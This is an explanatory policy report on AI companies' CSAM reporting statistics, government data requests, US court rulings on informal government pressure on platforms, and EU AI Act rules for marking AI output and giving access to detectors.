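Federal law requires US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services to report it to the CyberTipline. The duty also covers attempts to entice children online and child sex trafficking. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and passes the reports to police. A report may include the material and information about the user, so a provider can link a file to a person for the police without a request or court order.

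OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, about 160 times the 794 government requests it received in the same period. Fewer users were involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file and counts supplements to earlier reports. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in that half-year. Its software matched a file to a list of known abuse images in 12,614 of them (84%), and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Most of Anthropic's reports therefore concern images that already existed, not images that Claude made.

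Press coverage missed this distinction when the national figures came out. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of these contained information that police could act on. NCMEC divides most of the remainder as follows:

| Generative-AI reports to NCMEC in 2025, excluding Amazon's 1.1 million | Number (at least) |
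|---|---|
| Users altered or otherwise engaged with an abuse file using AI, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | 133,000 |
| Users tried to generate abuse material by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
| Companies found abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
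| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

The breakdown doesn't show how many of these reports led police to a person. Amazon reports that were useless for that purpose made up at least 73% of the 2025 total.

Amazon's reports came from scanning training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written after Bloomberg investigated the reports in January 2026, explains that the company compared the data with hashes of known abuse images and ticked a box marked "Generative AI" when it reported a match. Of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, 380,000 came from Amazon, and according to Amazon none involved AI-generated material. Newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill had described an explosion of AI-made abuse images. Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced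 many false positives. Its reports contained neither the file nor the hash, so NCMEC couldn't identify the false positives. Amazon defended itself in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, saying it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't be actionable.

Reports about users can also contain too little information to be useful. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked the information needed to determine where the offense took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies, and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. NCMEC adds that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Charles Grassley wrote to companies in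 April with concerns that some had not supplied enough data to prosecute suspects.

NCMEC's figures also give a rare outside measure of how often companies identify AI-made files. From 2023 to 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files to the tipline flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated, about 7% of the staff's number, although the form has had an option for this since October 2023. Some companies host files made with other firms' tools and may have no way to recognize them, but a company that does recognize one is not required to flag it.

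### What the companies count

Only a few providers publish figures on government requests that are informative about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do so every six months, and their reports cover little else because AI is their whole business. Microsoft and Meta publish combined totals for all their services. The Meta figures come from a summary of the company's report by Voronoi, a data visualization site. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the following half-year's figures because Meta changed its publishing schedule. A dash in the table marks a number missing from the summary figures.

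| Company | Period | Requests | Accounts | Share answered with data | AI products separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 794 (620 non-content, 146 content, 28 emergency) | – | – | Yes, in effect |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 309 (224 non-content, 75 content, 10 emergency) | 392 with data disclosed | 68% | Yes, in effect |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 22 (20 non-content, 2 content), plus 7 to preserve data | 63, plus 29 to preserve | 41% | Yes, in effect |
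| Microsoft, consumer services | July–December 2025 | 27,412 | – | 66% | No |
| Microsoft, enterprise customers | July–December 2025 | 190 | – | 49% | No |
| Meta | January–June 2025 | 374,516, about 46,000 of them emergency | – | 78.7% | No |

Google's *Transparency Report* also gives half-yearly numbers of requests and accounts, and the share of requests in which Google disclosed some information. *Google User Data Requests*, an independent site that compiles the data from 2009 onward, breaks them down by country and type of legal process and shows business cloud customers separately. Gemini isn't one of its categories, so a warrant for someone's Gemini prompts would be counted in the same total as warrants for email. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* lists Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus among the services it covers, but not Meta AI.

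The clearest trend is at OpenAI, which reported receiving 71 requests in the second half of 2024, 309 a year later and 794 in the first half of 2026, an elevenfold increase in 18 months. The numbers are still tiny for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Requests for content rose just as fast, from 13 to 146, so police are asking for conversations more often, not only for names.

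These totals exclude national security requests, because US law allows companies to report them only in ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests for the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Microsoft received between 0 and 499 foreign intelligence orders for content in the first half of 2025, but they affected more than 33,500 accounts.

### Why the shares can't be ranked

The figures in the table don't show that Anthropic protects its users better than Meta does. One reason is that Anthropic's share is based on only 22 requests, so answering two more of them would have raised it from 41% to 50%.

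The overall share of requests for which a company supplies data also depends on the mix of requests. OpenAI supplied data for 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests in the second half of 2025, perhaps because a judge has already approved the warrant for content. If two companies both supplied data at these rates, but content requests made up 10% of one company's total and 90% of the other's, the first would report an overall share of 67% and the second 81%. Emergency requests distort the overall share further. OpenAI answered one out of ten, while Meta handles tens of thousands in a half-year.

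Companies also count different things. OpenAI reports the number of accounts whose data it disclosed, whereas Anthropic appears to report the number named in requests, whether or not it disclosed anything. Microsoft separates consumer requests it rejected (20.6%) from those for which it found no data (13%). The other reports in the table combine the two, so they don't show how often a company protected its users by refusing a request, such as a vague subpoena. A company may find nothing because it deleted the data or because the request contained a mistyped address.

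Google's *EU DSA Report* warns that the figures Google publishes voluntarily aren't necessarily comparable with those European law requires, because the methods differ.

### Labels in the European reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to regularly publish figures on how they moderate content. For its 2025 report, OpenAI lists actions taken after government orders, user notices and complaints, and the use of automated tools and human moderators, but not a count of content labeled as AI-made. Anthropic's first report under the Act covers May to December 2025 and only certain features of Claude's website. Large platforms also report under a European code on disinformation. Meta's report under that code describes a gradual rollout of AI disclosures for advertisements in the second half of 2025.

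A count of labels would be of limited use anyway, because readers wouldn't know how many AI-made posts the platform had missed. Indicator's audits measured this for a small sample, since the testers knew that every post they uploaded was AI-made. A platform could run the same test on itself and publish the share it caught, broken down by the tool that made the file.

### What a useful report would add

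OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on government requests don't list requests that start from a file or a prompt separately. The warrant from the dark web investigation would appear in OpenAI's table as one more content request, just like a warrant for a named person's account, and the public knows about it only because the court unsealed it. The reports also don't show how many people a company refused access to a detector, how many disputed a result, or how many informal contacts came from officials. The next section covers the legal limits on those contacts. An official who asks a provider only whether its AI made a certain picture may not be asking for user data, so the question would probably never appear in these tables, even if the answer settled a political dispute.

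Other transparency reports already show how to present most of the missing figures. Snap, which owns Snapchat, divides the US requests it receives by legal instrument and gives the number of accounts and the share of requests answered for each. In one period it received 15,104 search warrants and produced data for 86.3% of them, compared with 67.7% of 3,081 emergency requests. An AI provider could use the same layout and add a row for reverse requests, with the number of accounts that matched and the number it disclosed. Readers could then see whether a typical search exposed one person or hundreds. The report would also need to state how long the company keeps prompts and outputs, since that determines which files it can trace.

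Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. Publishing the number of verdicts, appeals and reversals for its text detector would likewise show how often people contest a result and how often they turn out to be right. Figures on detector access could be equally simple, with applications and refusals counted separately for journalists, researchers, schools and government agencies.

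Companies may object that publishing small numbers could alert a suspect or expose a particular investigation. An exact figure published a year late would rarely help a suspect, and it would be more informative than a wide range. OpenAI's range of 0 to 249 national security requests, for example, could mean none or nearly as many as it received from ordinary police. Outsiders could compare some exact figures with court records, but only as judges unseal the warrants.

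## Court rulings on informal government pressure

An official who wants a provider to relabel a video or keep quiet about a detection result can simply call the company. American courts have considered such pressure mostly in cases about books, credit cards, insurance and social media. The outcome usually depends on whether the official threatened the company and whether that threat, rather than the company's own judgment, caused the harm.

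### Why the First Amendment binds officials and not companies

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make laws abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and the Supreme Court has applied the same limit to other federal officials and to the states. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so Google can refuse to let a reporter use its detector without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Companies also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform such as Facebook generally engages in protected expression when it chooses which posts to show, remove or label.

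A person harmed by an official's request can therefore sue the official, or try to show that the company's decision was really the government's. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) makes the second option very difficult. Medicaid patients in New York nursing homes sued state officials because the homes had decided, without an adequate hearing, to discharge them or move them to cheaper care. New York licensed the homes, paid most of their patients' bills and adjusted those payments after each decision. The Supreme Court still held that the state wasn't responsible, because private doctors and administrators had made the decisions on medical grounds that the state hadn't set. Approving a private decision afterwards doesn't make a state responsible for it. The state normally must have used "coercive power" or given such "significant encouragement" that the law must treat the decision as the state's own.

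This is why a company acts lawfully when it freely agrees to an official's request, and the official usually does too. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), California election officials had used a reporting channel run by Twitter to flag a lawyer's post alleging election fraud. Twitter labeled the post and later suspended him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him because the officials had made no threats and Twitter had applied its own rules. Many similar suits have failed. A post written after one of those rulings puts the defendants' record in the Ninth Circuit at six wins out of six. It appears in the list of jawboning cases in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed these suits for years.

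### Threats through a go-between

Courts rule against officials who use threats to make a private company silence someone else. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people, asked for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution to the state attorney general. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but a police officer visited the distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and the distributor stopped selling the books and returned his unsold copies. The publishers sued and won, although the commission had written to the distributor and not to them. The Supreme Court reasoned that people don't lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

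In *Bantam Books*, the Court left officers free to consult informally with people suspected of breaking a valid law, if the purpose is to help them comply, as quoted in the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025). *Vullo* also describes an earlier case in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, found a threat in a letter that never mentioned punishment. A New York City borough president had asked a billboard company to take down a controversial display paid for by a church. He wrote on official letterhead, invoked his authority, told the company to contact his legal counsel, and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" it earned from billboards in the borough.

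An official's threat can be illegal even when the official has no power to carry it out. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site whose adult section he blamed for sex trafficking. His letters referred to the federal money-laundering law, and both companies cut off the site within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ordered Dart to stop coercing or threatening the card companies and to send them a copy of its order. The court held that Dart's lack of authority to prosecute the companies didn't matter, because he had used his office to make them fear legal trouble. Visa had said it didn't feel threatened, but Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight because he thought an executive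 was unlikely to admit being afraid of a sheriff.

### The factors in *NRA v. Vullo*

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2024 in a case from New York. Maria Vullo headed the state department that regulates banks and insurers. Her staff had found that insurance programs endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, broke state law. After a school shooting in Florida killed 17 people in February 2018, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she told them Lloyd's could avoid liability for infractions if it helped her campaign against gun groups. Two months later she sent guidance letters encouraging banks and insurers to review any relationships with the NRA, and Lloyd's then ended its NRA business.

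The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff has to show conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat" of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been weighing four factors, and the justices accepted them as useful guides but not as a complete test:

- the official's word choice and tone
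- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

The insurance programs were illegal, as the NRA conceded, but a regulator can't use a valid case to suppress someone's speech. Lloyd's only sold insurance and published nothing for the NRA, so officials can violate the First Amendment by pressing a speaker's business partners to cut ties, even if those partners have nothing to do with the speech. A company whose detector a newsroom depends on is this kind of business partner.

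The NRA nevertheless lost its case against Vullo in July 2025, when the Second Circuit granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Those rulings had involved pressure on speakers or on those who carried their words, and the judges decided that a reasonable official in 2018 might not have known that pressure on an insurer was also illegal. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on February 23, 2026. An official who did the same today would find immunity harder to claim, because the 2024 decision covers such conduct.

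The Second Circuit also separated two theories that the NRA had combined. Coercion involves an official threatening a company to change its future conduct, while retaliation involves an official punishing someone for past speech. An official can defeat a retaliation claim by showing that they would have taken the same action without the speech. If a provider lost a government contract after releasing an embarrassing detection result, its claim would be for retaliation.

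### Standing in *Murthy v. Missouri*

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed the largest claim so far over informal government pressure without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. District Judge Terry Doughty issued a broad order against many agencies in July 2023, and an appeals court narrowed it but kept its core.

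The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order about future conduct, a plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict that plaintiff's posts because of something one of the officials did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion required evidence linking a specific official, platform, topic and plaintiff, which the plaintiffs couldn't supply. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun to restrict COVID-19 content before many of the officials' contacts with them. Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist, had the best evidence of past harm, but the government's campaign had largely ended by the time she sued, so she couldn't show that she was likely to be harmed again.

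The Court also rejected the argument that everyone who reads social media has a right to hear people whom officials silence. Listeners can sue only if they have a concrete connection to the speaker. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, warned that the outcome left the campaign as "an attractive model for future officials", in a passage quoted by the Standing for Freedom Center, an advocacy group. A suit over an AI label or detection result would face the same obstacle to proving government influence, because the company could always have had its own reasons for the decision.

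### How *Missouri v. Biden* ended

The case went back to Judge Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence of standing. Donald Trump then took office and issued an executive order condemning the previous administration's contacts with platforms, so the defendants now agreed with much of the complaint. Two of the original plaintiffs left the case because they had joined agencies they were suing. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health.

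The two sides settled in March 2026. According to Particle's *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*, Doughty approved the agreement without ruling on the larger constitutional questions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* lasts ten years and bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening platforms with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's office described the decree as a power to enforce free speech against the federal government.

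The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and it doesn't bind the White House or the FBI. Only the parties can enforce it. They must first give the agency at least 15 business days to correct a violation, after which the court can only order the offending statement removed or retracted and declare it void. Officials can still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't add a threat. The decree doesn't mention AI providers, watermarks or detectors. An official who pressed Google to hide a result from its detector wouldn't violate it.

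### The removal of ICE-tracking apps and groups

The Trump administration soon faced jawboning suits too. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers are, along with similar apps. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had "reached out to Apple today demanding" the removal. According to Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025), the app's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued that December, accusing officials of coercing Apple and threatening to prosecute him. The EFF, a digital rights group that helps represent him, counts more than a million ICEBlock users.

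As of mid-November 2026, the docket in Aaron's case showed no ruling on the government's March 2026 motion to dismiss. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government pointed to the lack of an explicit threat and argued that Apple had independent reasons to remove the app. Aaron replied that Bondi had taken credit for the removal. He also described harm to himself, saying that after four officials warned publicly that he was under investigation, he abandoned an Android version, changed his travel plans and switched to encrypted communication. Calvert (2026), a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, expects the case to depend on what Bondi told Apple in private. The EFF has sued separately for records of the contacts.

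A parallel case in Chicago moved faster. After officials contacted Facebook and Apple, Facebook removed "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group Kassandra Rosado ran, and Apple removed Eyes Up, an app Mark Hodges created for sharing videos of ICE operations. Rosado and Hodges sued in February 2026, and on April 17 Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win.

He attributed the removals to the government for three reasons, which Eric Goldman's blog sets out. Facebook and Apple had reviewed the group and the app and found that they followed the rules, both companies reversed themselves right after officials contacted them, and officials publicly took credit. He also found implied threats in public statements in which Bondi and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, demanded the removals and talked about prosecutions. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*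 bars officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook to suppress the group, wording close to that of the order against Sheriff Dart.

In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the government tried to have the case dismissed in June (Gibson and Hefter, 2026). On November 12 it agreed to a permanent injunction, which the court granted, according to *VICTORY*, published by FIRE, the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs. The settlement came about 13 months after the removals, and the judge had no power to make Facebook or Apple restore anything. The government had therefore already achieved much of what it wanted, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

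### Why secrecy makes causation hard to prove

The Chicago plaintiffs won because officials boasted publicly about their requests to the companies. Eric Goldman's blog discusses whether the result would have been the same if Bondi and Noem had merely thanked the companies for their help. An official who learned from the case would make such requests privately. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the ruling went against the administration for a practice Trump had condemned on the day he took office.

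Without such statements, a plaintiff has to infer the cause from what the company did, and a company may act the same way under pressure as it would freely. For example, a provider might normally reject 80 of every 100 newsrooms that apply to use its text detector. Suppose officials secretly press it to reject 100 newsrooms that have criticized them, and it rejects them all. Twenty of the newsrooms lost access because of the pressure. But each newsroom, suing alone with no other evidence, would probably lose, because there is an 80% chance that the provider would have rejected it anyway.

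The company and the government hold most of the evidence that could break this deadlock. Plaintiffs can demand documents in a lawsuit, but often only after the judge accepts that their claim is plausible, and they may need those documents to show that it is. Public records laws cover the government's side of a conversation, with exceptions and delays, but not the company's side. The company has little reason to help, since admitting that it gave in would be embarrassing and could anger the official further. Because Dart had put his demand in a letter that the court could read, Posner could infer that Visa was afraid.

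Without a leak, a plaintiff's best evidence of government pressure is a sudden change in the company's behavior. If a newsroom had used a detector for a year and lost access the day after publishing a critical article, the company would need to explain why. An unanswered first application is not evidence of pressure.

### Pressure on an AI developer

In the best-known 2026 dispute between the government and an AI company, the threats were public. In February, Anthropic refused to let the US defense department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction,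 finding that the government was likely punishing the company for publicly criticizing the government's position. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under another statute while it considered the company's challenge. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

Although the dispute didn't concern watermarks or detectors, the companies that run those tools also sell AI to the government. The case shows how much an administration can do to a provider that refuses it. It also exposes a gap in the law. Courts look for a threat conveyed by an official, but a provider that saw how Anthropic was treated might agree to an official's polite request out of fear, without being threatened.

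### Detection tools in court

None of these jawboning cases concerns a tool that detects AI-made media or records its provenance. The courts have come closest in criminal cases about software that finds known child abuse images. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), AOL's software matched a file in a user's email to an image on a list, and AOL reported it. The appeals court rejected the user's argument that AOL had searched his mail on the government's behalf, because AOL had chosen to scan for its own business reasons and the law required it only to report what it found.

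That reasoning would probably cover a provider that reads its own watermarks voluntarily. It would be weaker if officials had pressed the provider to scan its users' files, because a private company that searches at the government's direction can become an agent of the government and so be bound by the Fourth Amendment.

People harmed by a company's failure to detect something have had little success in court either. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a $32.8 billion class action by child abuse victims who said that Apple had let people store abuse images on iCloud. The judge held that a 1996 law shields the company, according to *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (Chawake, 2026). Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that the judge also wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers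 to act. The case adds nothing to the law on jawboning, because the government had not pressured Apple, but it suggests that someone who wants a company to run a detector will have to rely on legislation rather than the courts.

### Four requests to the owner of a detector

Courts would have to apply these rulings to AI detection by analogy. In the requests that follow, a court could order the official to stop, but it couldn't normally order the company to make a different choice. Damages are harder to get. Federal law allows people to sue state and local officials for violating constitutional rights, subject to the immunity that protected Vullo. No similar statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue them for damages over First Amendment retaliation.

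Suppose an official asks a platform to put an AI label on a real video of a police shooting. The person who posted the video could sue because the label discredits their speech, and the platform could sue because the government can't force it to state something false. After *Murthy*, viewers generally couldn't sue. The poster would need evidence of a threat and of its effect, and the platform's detection records could be decisive. If its software had found no mark, and the label appeared an hour after the official called, the timing would be much like that in the Chicago case. The judge could forbid further pressure, but the platform could leave the label in place. The poster might then sue for defamation, because the 1996 law that protected Apple covers other people's content and not a platform's own statements. Vague wording such as "made or edited with AI" would make that claim difficult.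 If the official simply declares in public that the video is fake, nobody has a First Amendment claim, even if the statement is false.

An official might ask a provider to withhold a detection result, for example when a newsroom asks whether the provider's software altered a government photo. The provider's right to speak is the one most clearly at stake. The newsroom has a right to receive information only from someone willing to give it, so it must show that the provider would have answered without the official's request, perhaps with a draft reply or a record of answering similar questions from other newsrooms. The provider could sue more easily but might prefer not to. Even if a suit succeeded completely, the provider could still choose not to answer. When Google told The Intercept that it had nothing to offer about the White House arrest photo, the reporters had no way to learn why.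 Nothing public suggests that any official had asked Google to keep quiet, but its reply would not have revealed such a request.

An official's request that a provider deny a newsroom access to its detector fits *Vullo* best, with the provider in the position of Lloyd's. The newsroom's right to report without punishment is at stake, and its own clear injury makes standing easier to establish than in *Murthy*. The newsroom would still need evidence that the official conveyed a threat and meant to punish its reporting. A message urging the provider to "review its relationship" with the newsroom could be enough if it came from an agency that regulates the provider or buys its products. The official could reply that the newsroom had broken the detector's terms, for example by publishing scores that help forgers, and that the provider would have removed it anyway. If the newsroom won, the judge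 could bar further pressure, but the provider could still refuse to restore access.

An official might ask a provider which anonymous account made a mocking picture of a senator. Such a request affects the privacy of the account records and the satirist's right to speak anonymously, which the Supreme Court recognized in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It differs from the other requests because the provider isn't free to agree. Outside emergencies and a few other exceptions, the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand customer records to the government voluntarily. The satirist therefore doesn't need to prove that the official threatened the provider. A provider that knowingly gave the name without a subpoena or other legal process could owe at least $1,000 in damages under the Act.

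A satirist can challenge government pressure on a company only after learning of it, so much depends on whether the company resists. In 2017 US customs officials used an administrative summons to demand that Twitter identify an account critical of Trump's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the officials withdrew the summons the next day. If Twitter had complied quietly, the account's owner might never have had a chance to object.

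### The case for and against informal contact

Officials often have good reasons to contact a provider informally. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. An investigator who can simply ask a voice-cloning company whether its software made such a recording may stop the next round of calls before the company would have answered a formal demand. Foreign influence operations and child exploitation also call for a quick response, and governments have information about them that companies lack.

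Restricting contact between officials and platforms can also disrupt work against election interference. After Doughty's July 2023 order, the State Department canceled a regular meeting with Facebook about election threats. That November, Meta reported that the US government had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference. The order had exceptions for national security and crime, but officials evidently didn't want to risk relying on them. Private people can also be deterred from speaking. In *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, Masnick (2026) argues that a suit accusing disinformation researchers of helping the government censor speech had already silenced them by the time it was dismissed in 2026.

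But officials have power over companies that depend on the government for contracts, approvals and lenient enforcement, so a request may work as a threat whatever its wording, and the people it harms aren't part of the conversation. Officials can also pressure those who check the companies' work. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy that was ostensibly against censorship, finding that it likely targeted people for protected views and for work on content moderation (Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*).

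Officials may also have a personal interest in a detector's result. The White House has a stake when the picture came from its own account, while an agency warning about a fake bank recording does not. In *Murthy*, outsiders could see that a post had disappeared and compare it with others that stayed up. But when a provider holds the only detection key, no outsider can rerun the check to see whether an official changed the result.

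This difference suggests drawing the line between sharing information with a provider and asking it to change, delay or hide a result. A wrong tip that a recording is a foreign forgery does limited harm, because the provider can test the file itself before acting. A request to alter or withhold a result corrupts the test everyone else relies on, and the provider can't correct for it by running the detector again. The consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden* makes a similar distinction. It allows officials to share information that companies may use as they wish, but forbids the three agencies to direct the companies' moderation decisions. Current law reaches most of the harmful requests only when an official attaches a threat and someone can prove it.

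## Laws that require marking and detection

Legislatures can require a provider to mark its output or open its detector, which courts can rarely do. Between September 2025 and August 2026, rules that turn some of the companies' choices into legal duties took effect in China, India, the European Union and California. The four regimes differ most in who may run a check and how easily a mark can be traced to a person.

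### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art.

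New systems have had to comply since August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2. Files made available before August 2 need no mark, according to *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Detectors will therefore keep returning "no mark found" for many older fakes, even if companies fully obey the law.

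Under the guidelines on the article that the European Commission (2026) published on July 20, a provider must both mark its output and make a means of detection available. By this reading, the text watermark that Anthropic introduced weeks before any outsider could check it would not have been enough by itself. People must also be informed "at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret this as the moment when someone chooses to check a file, so the provider doesn't have to label it visibly. Businesses and others who use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly.

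The guidelines are more ambitious about who controls the detector. They call for providers to rely on public industry standards that anyone can build into a checking tool, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. No such standard exists for watermarks, so a provider may use its own detector or a shared one until a secure, provider-neutral alternative emerges. The Commission thus regards a company's exclusive control of its watermark detector as temporary, but it set no end date. The wait could be long because a detector on everyone's device couldn't safely contain the secret key, and public-key watermarks aren't yet practical.

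The Act requires no mark when AI is used for standard editing, which the guidelines take to include grammar correction, translation, color adjustment and the blurring of faces. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The privacy blurring in the Ro Khanna photograph would probably have been exempt. Providers may still mark exempt output, as Anthropic does with text that Claude proofreads. The guidelines also exclude source code, which helps providers because text watermarks barely work on code.

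The Act also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Investigators can therefore send a suspect an unmarked synthetic photograph or voice message.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU and order a company to explain its system, and it must publish its decisions on violations. It can also act on complaints, so a newsroom that can't get content checked by a company can complain to the AI Office.

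The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with €100 billion in turnover could owe up to €3 billion, while a startup with €2 million could owe up to €60,000. To enforce an order, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €13.7 million a day for the larger company.

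### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) doesn't specify which marks to use, what a check may cost or who must have access to one. Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts filled in these details in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, completed in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs commits to every measure worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. The Commission has judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies.

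Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs in two layers, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements of the Act. The first layer is signed metadata stating that AI generated or changed the content, and the second is an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Detection is still unreliable at about that length.

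Fingerprints and logs are optional and can't replace the two layers. A signatory that uses them must limit them to outputs, set short retention periods and give users control over what it stores. The Code explicitly does not create a general commitment to keep prompts.

#### Who gets a detector

Signatories must provide a free detector for every mark they use. The detector must be open to the general public if the public may encounter the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who submits very large numbers of files. No provider may charge fees or limit volume for regulators, police, media organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, civil society groups, or the "trusted flaggers" that report illegal content under EU law.

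This may be the Code's most valuable provision for researchers, because it allows the bulk checks that Susser and colleagues need to measure AI content across a whole platform. Their method also depends on error rates for edited files, which the Code requires signatories to measure but does not clearly require them to publish.

Because text watermarks are less reliable, a signatory may restrict its detector for plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard. The experts come from the same groups that get unlimited checks, and the provider must admit them "subject to appropriate access controls and safeguards". OpenAI's case-by-case approvals and Anthropic's preview for eligible organizations both fit this description. The Code sets no deadline for answering an application and no procedure for appealing a refusal. A student or job applicant accused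 of using AI isn't on the list of eligible groups, although a school that makes the accusation could qualify.

Police access also makes the detector a surveillance tool. An agency could run a suspect's published posts, or those of thousands of activists, through a text detector for free and learn which were probably written with a particular company's AI. Huang and colleagues warned that anyone with an unrestricted detector could do this kind of profiling. The result wouldn't identify an account, and EU data protection law still applies to the agency. But the Code's own safeguards mainly protect the person who submits a file and do little for the person who wrote it.

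#### What the answer must contain

A signatory's detector must show, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or a forensic classifier. It must also report any additional information it finds in the mark. The literal wording could cover a customer number, but the guidelines in practice rule this out by telling providers not to process information about a file's creator for marking and detection.

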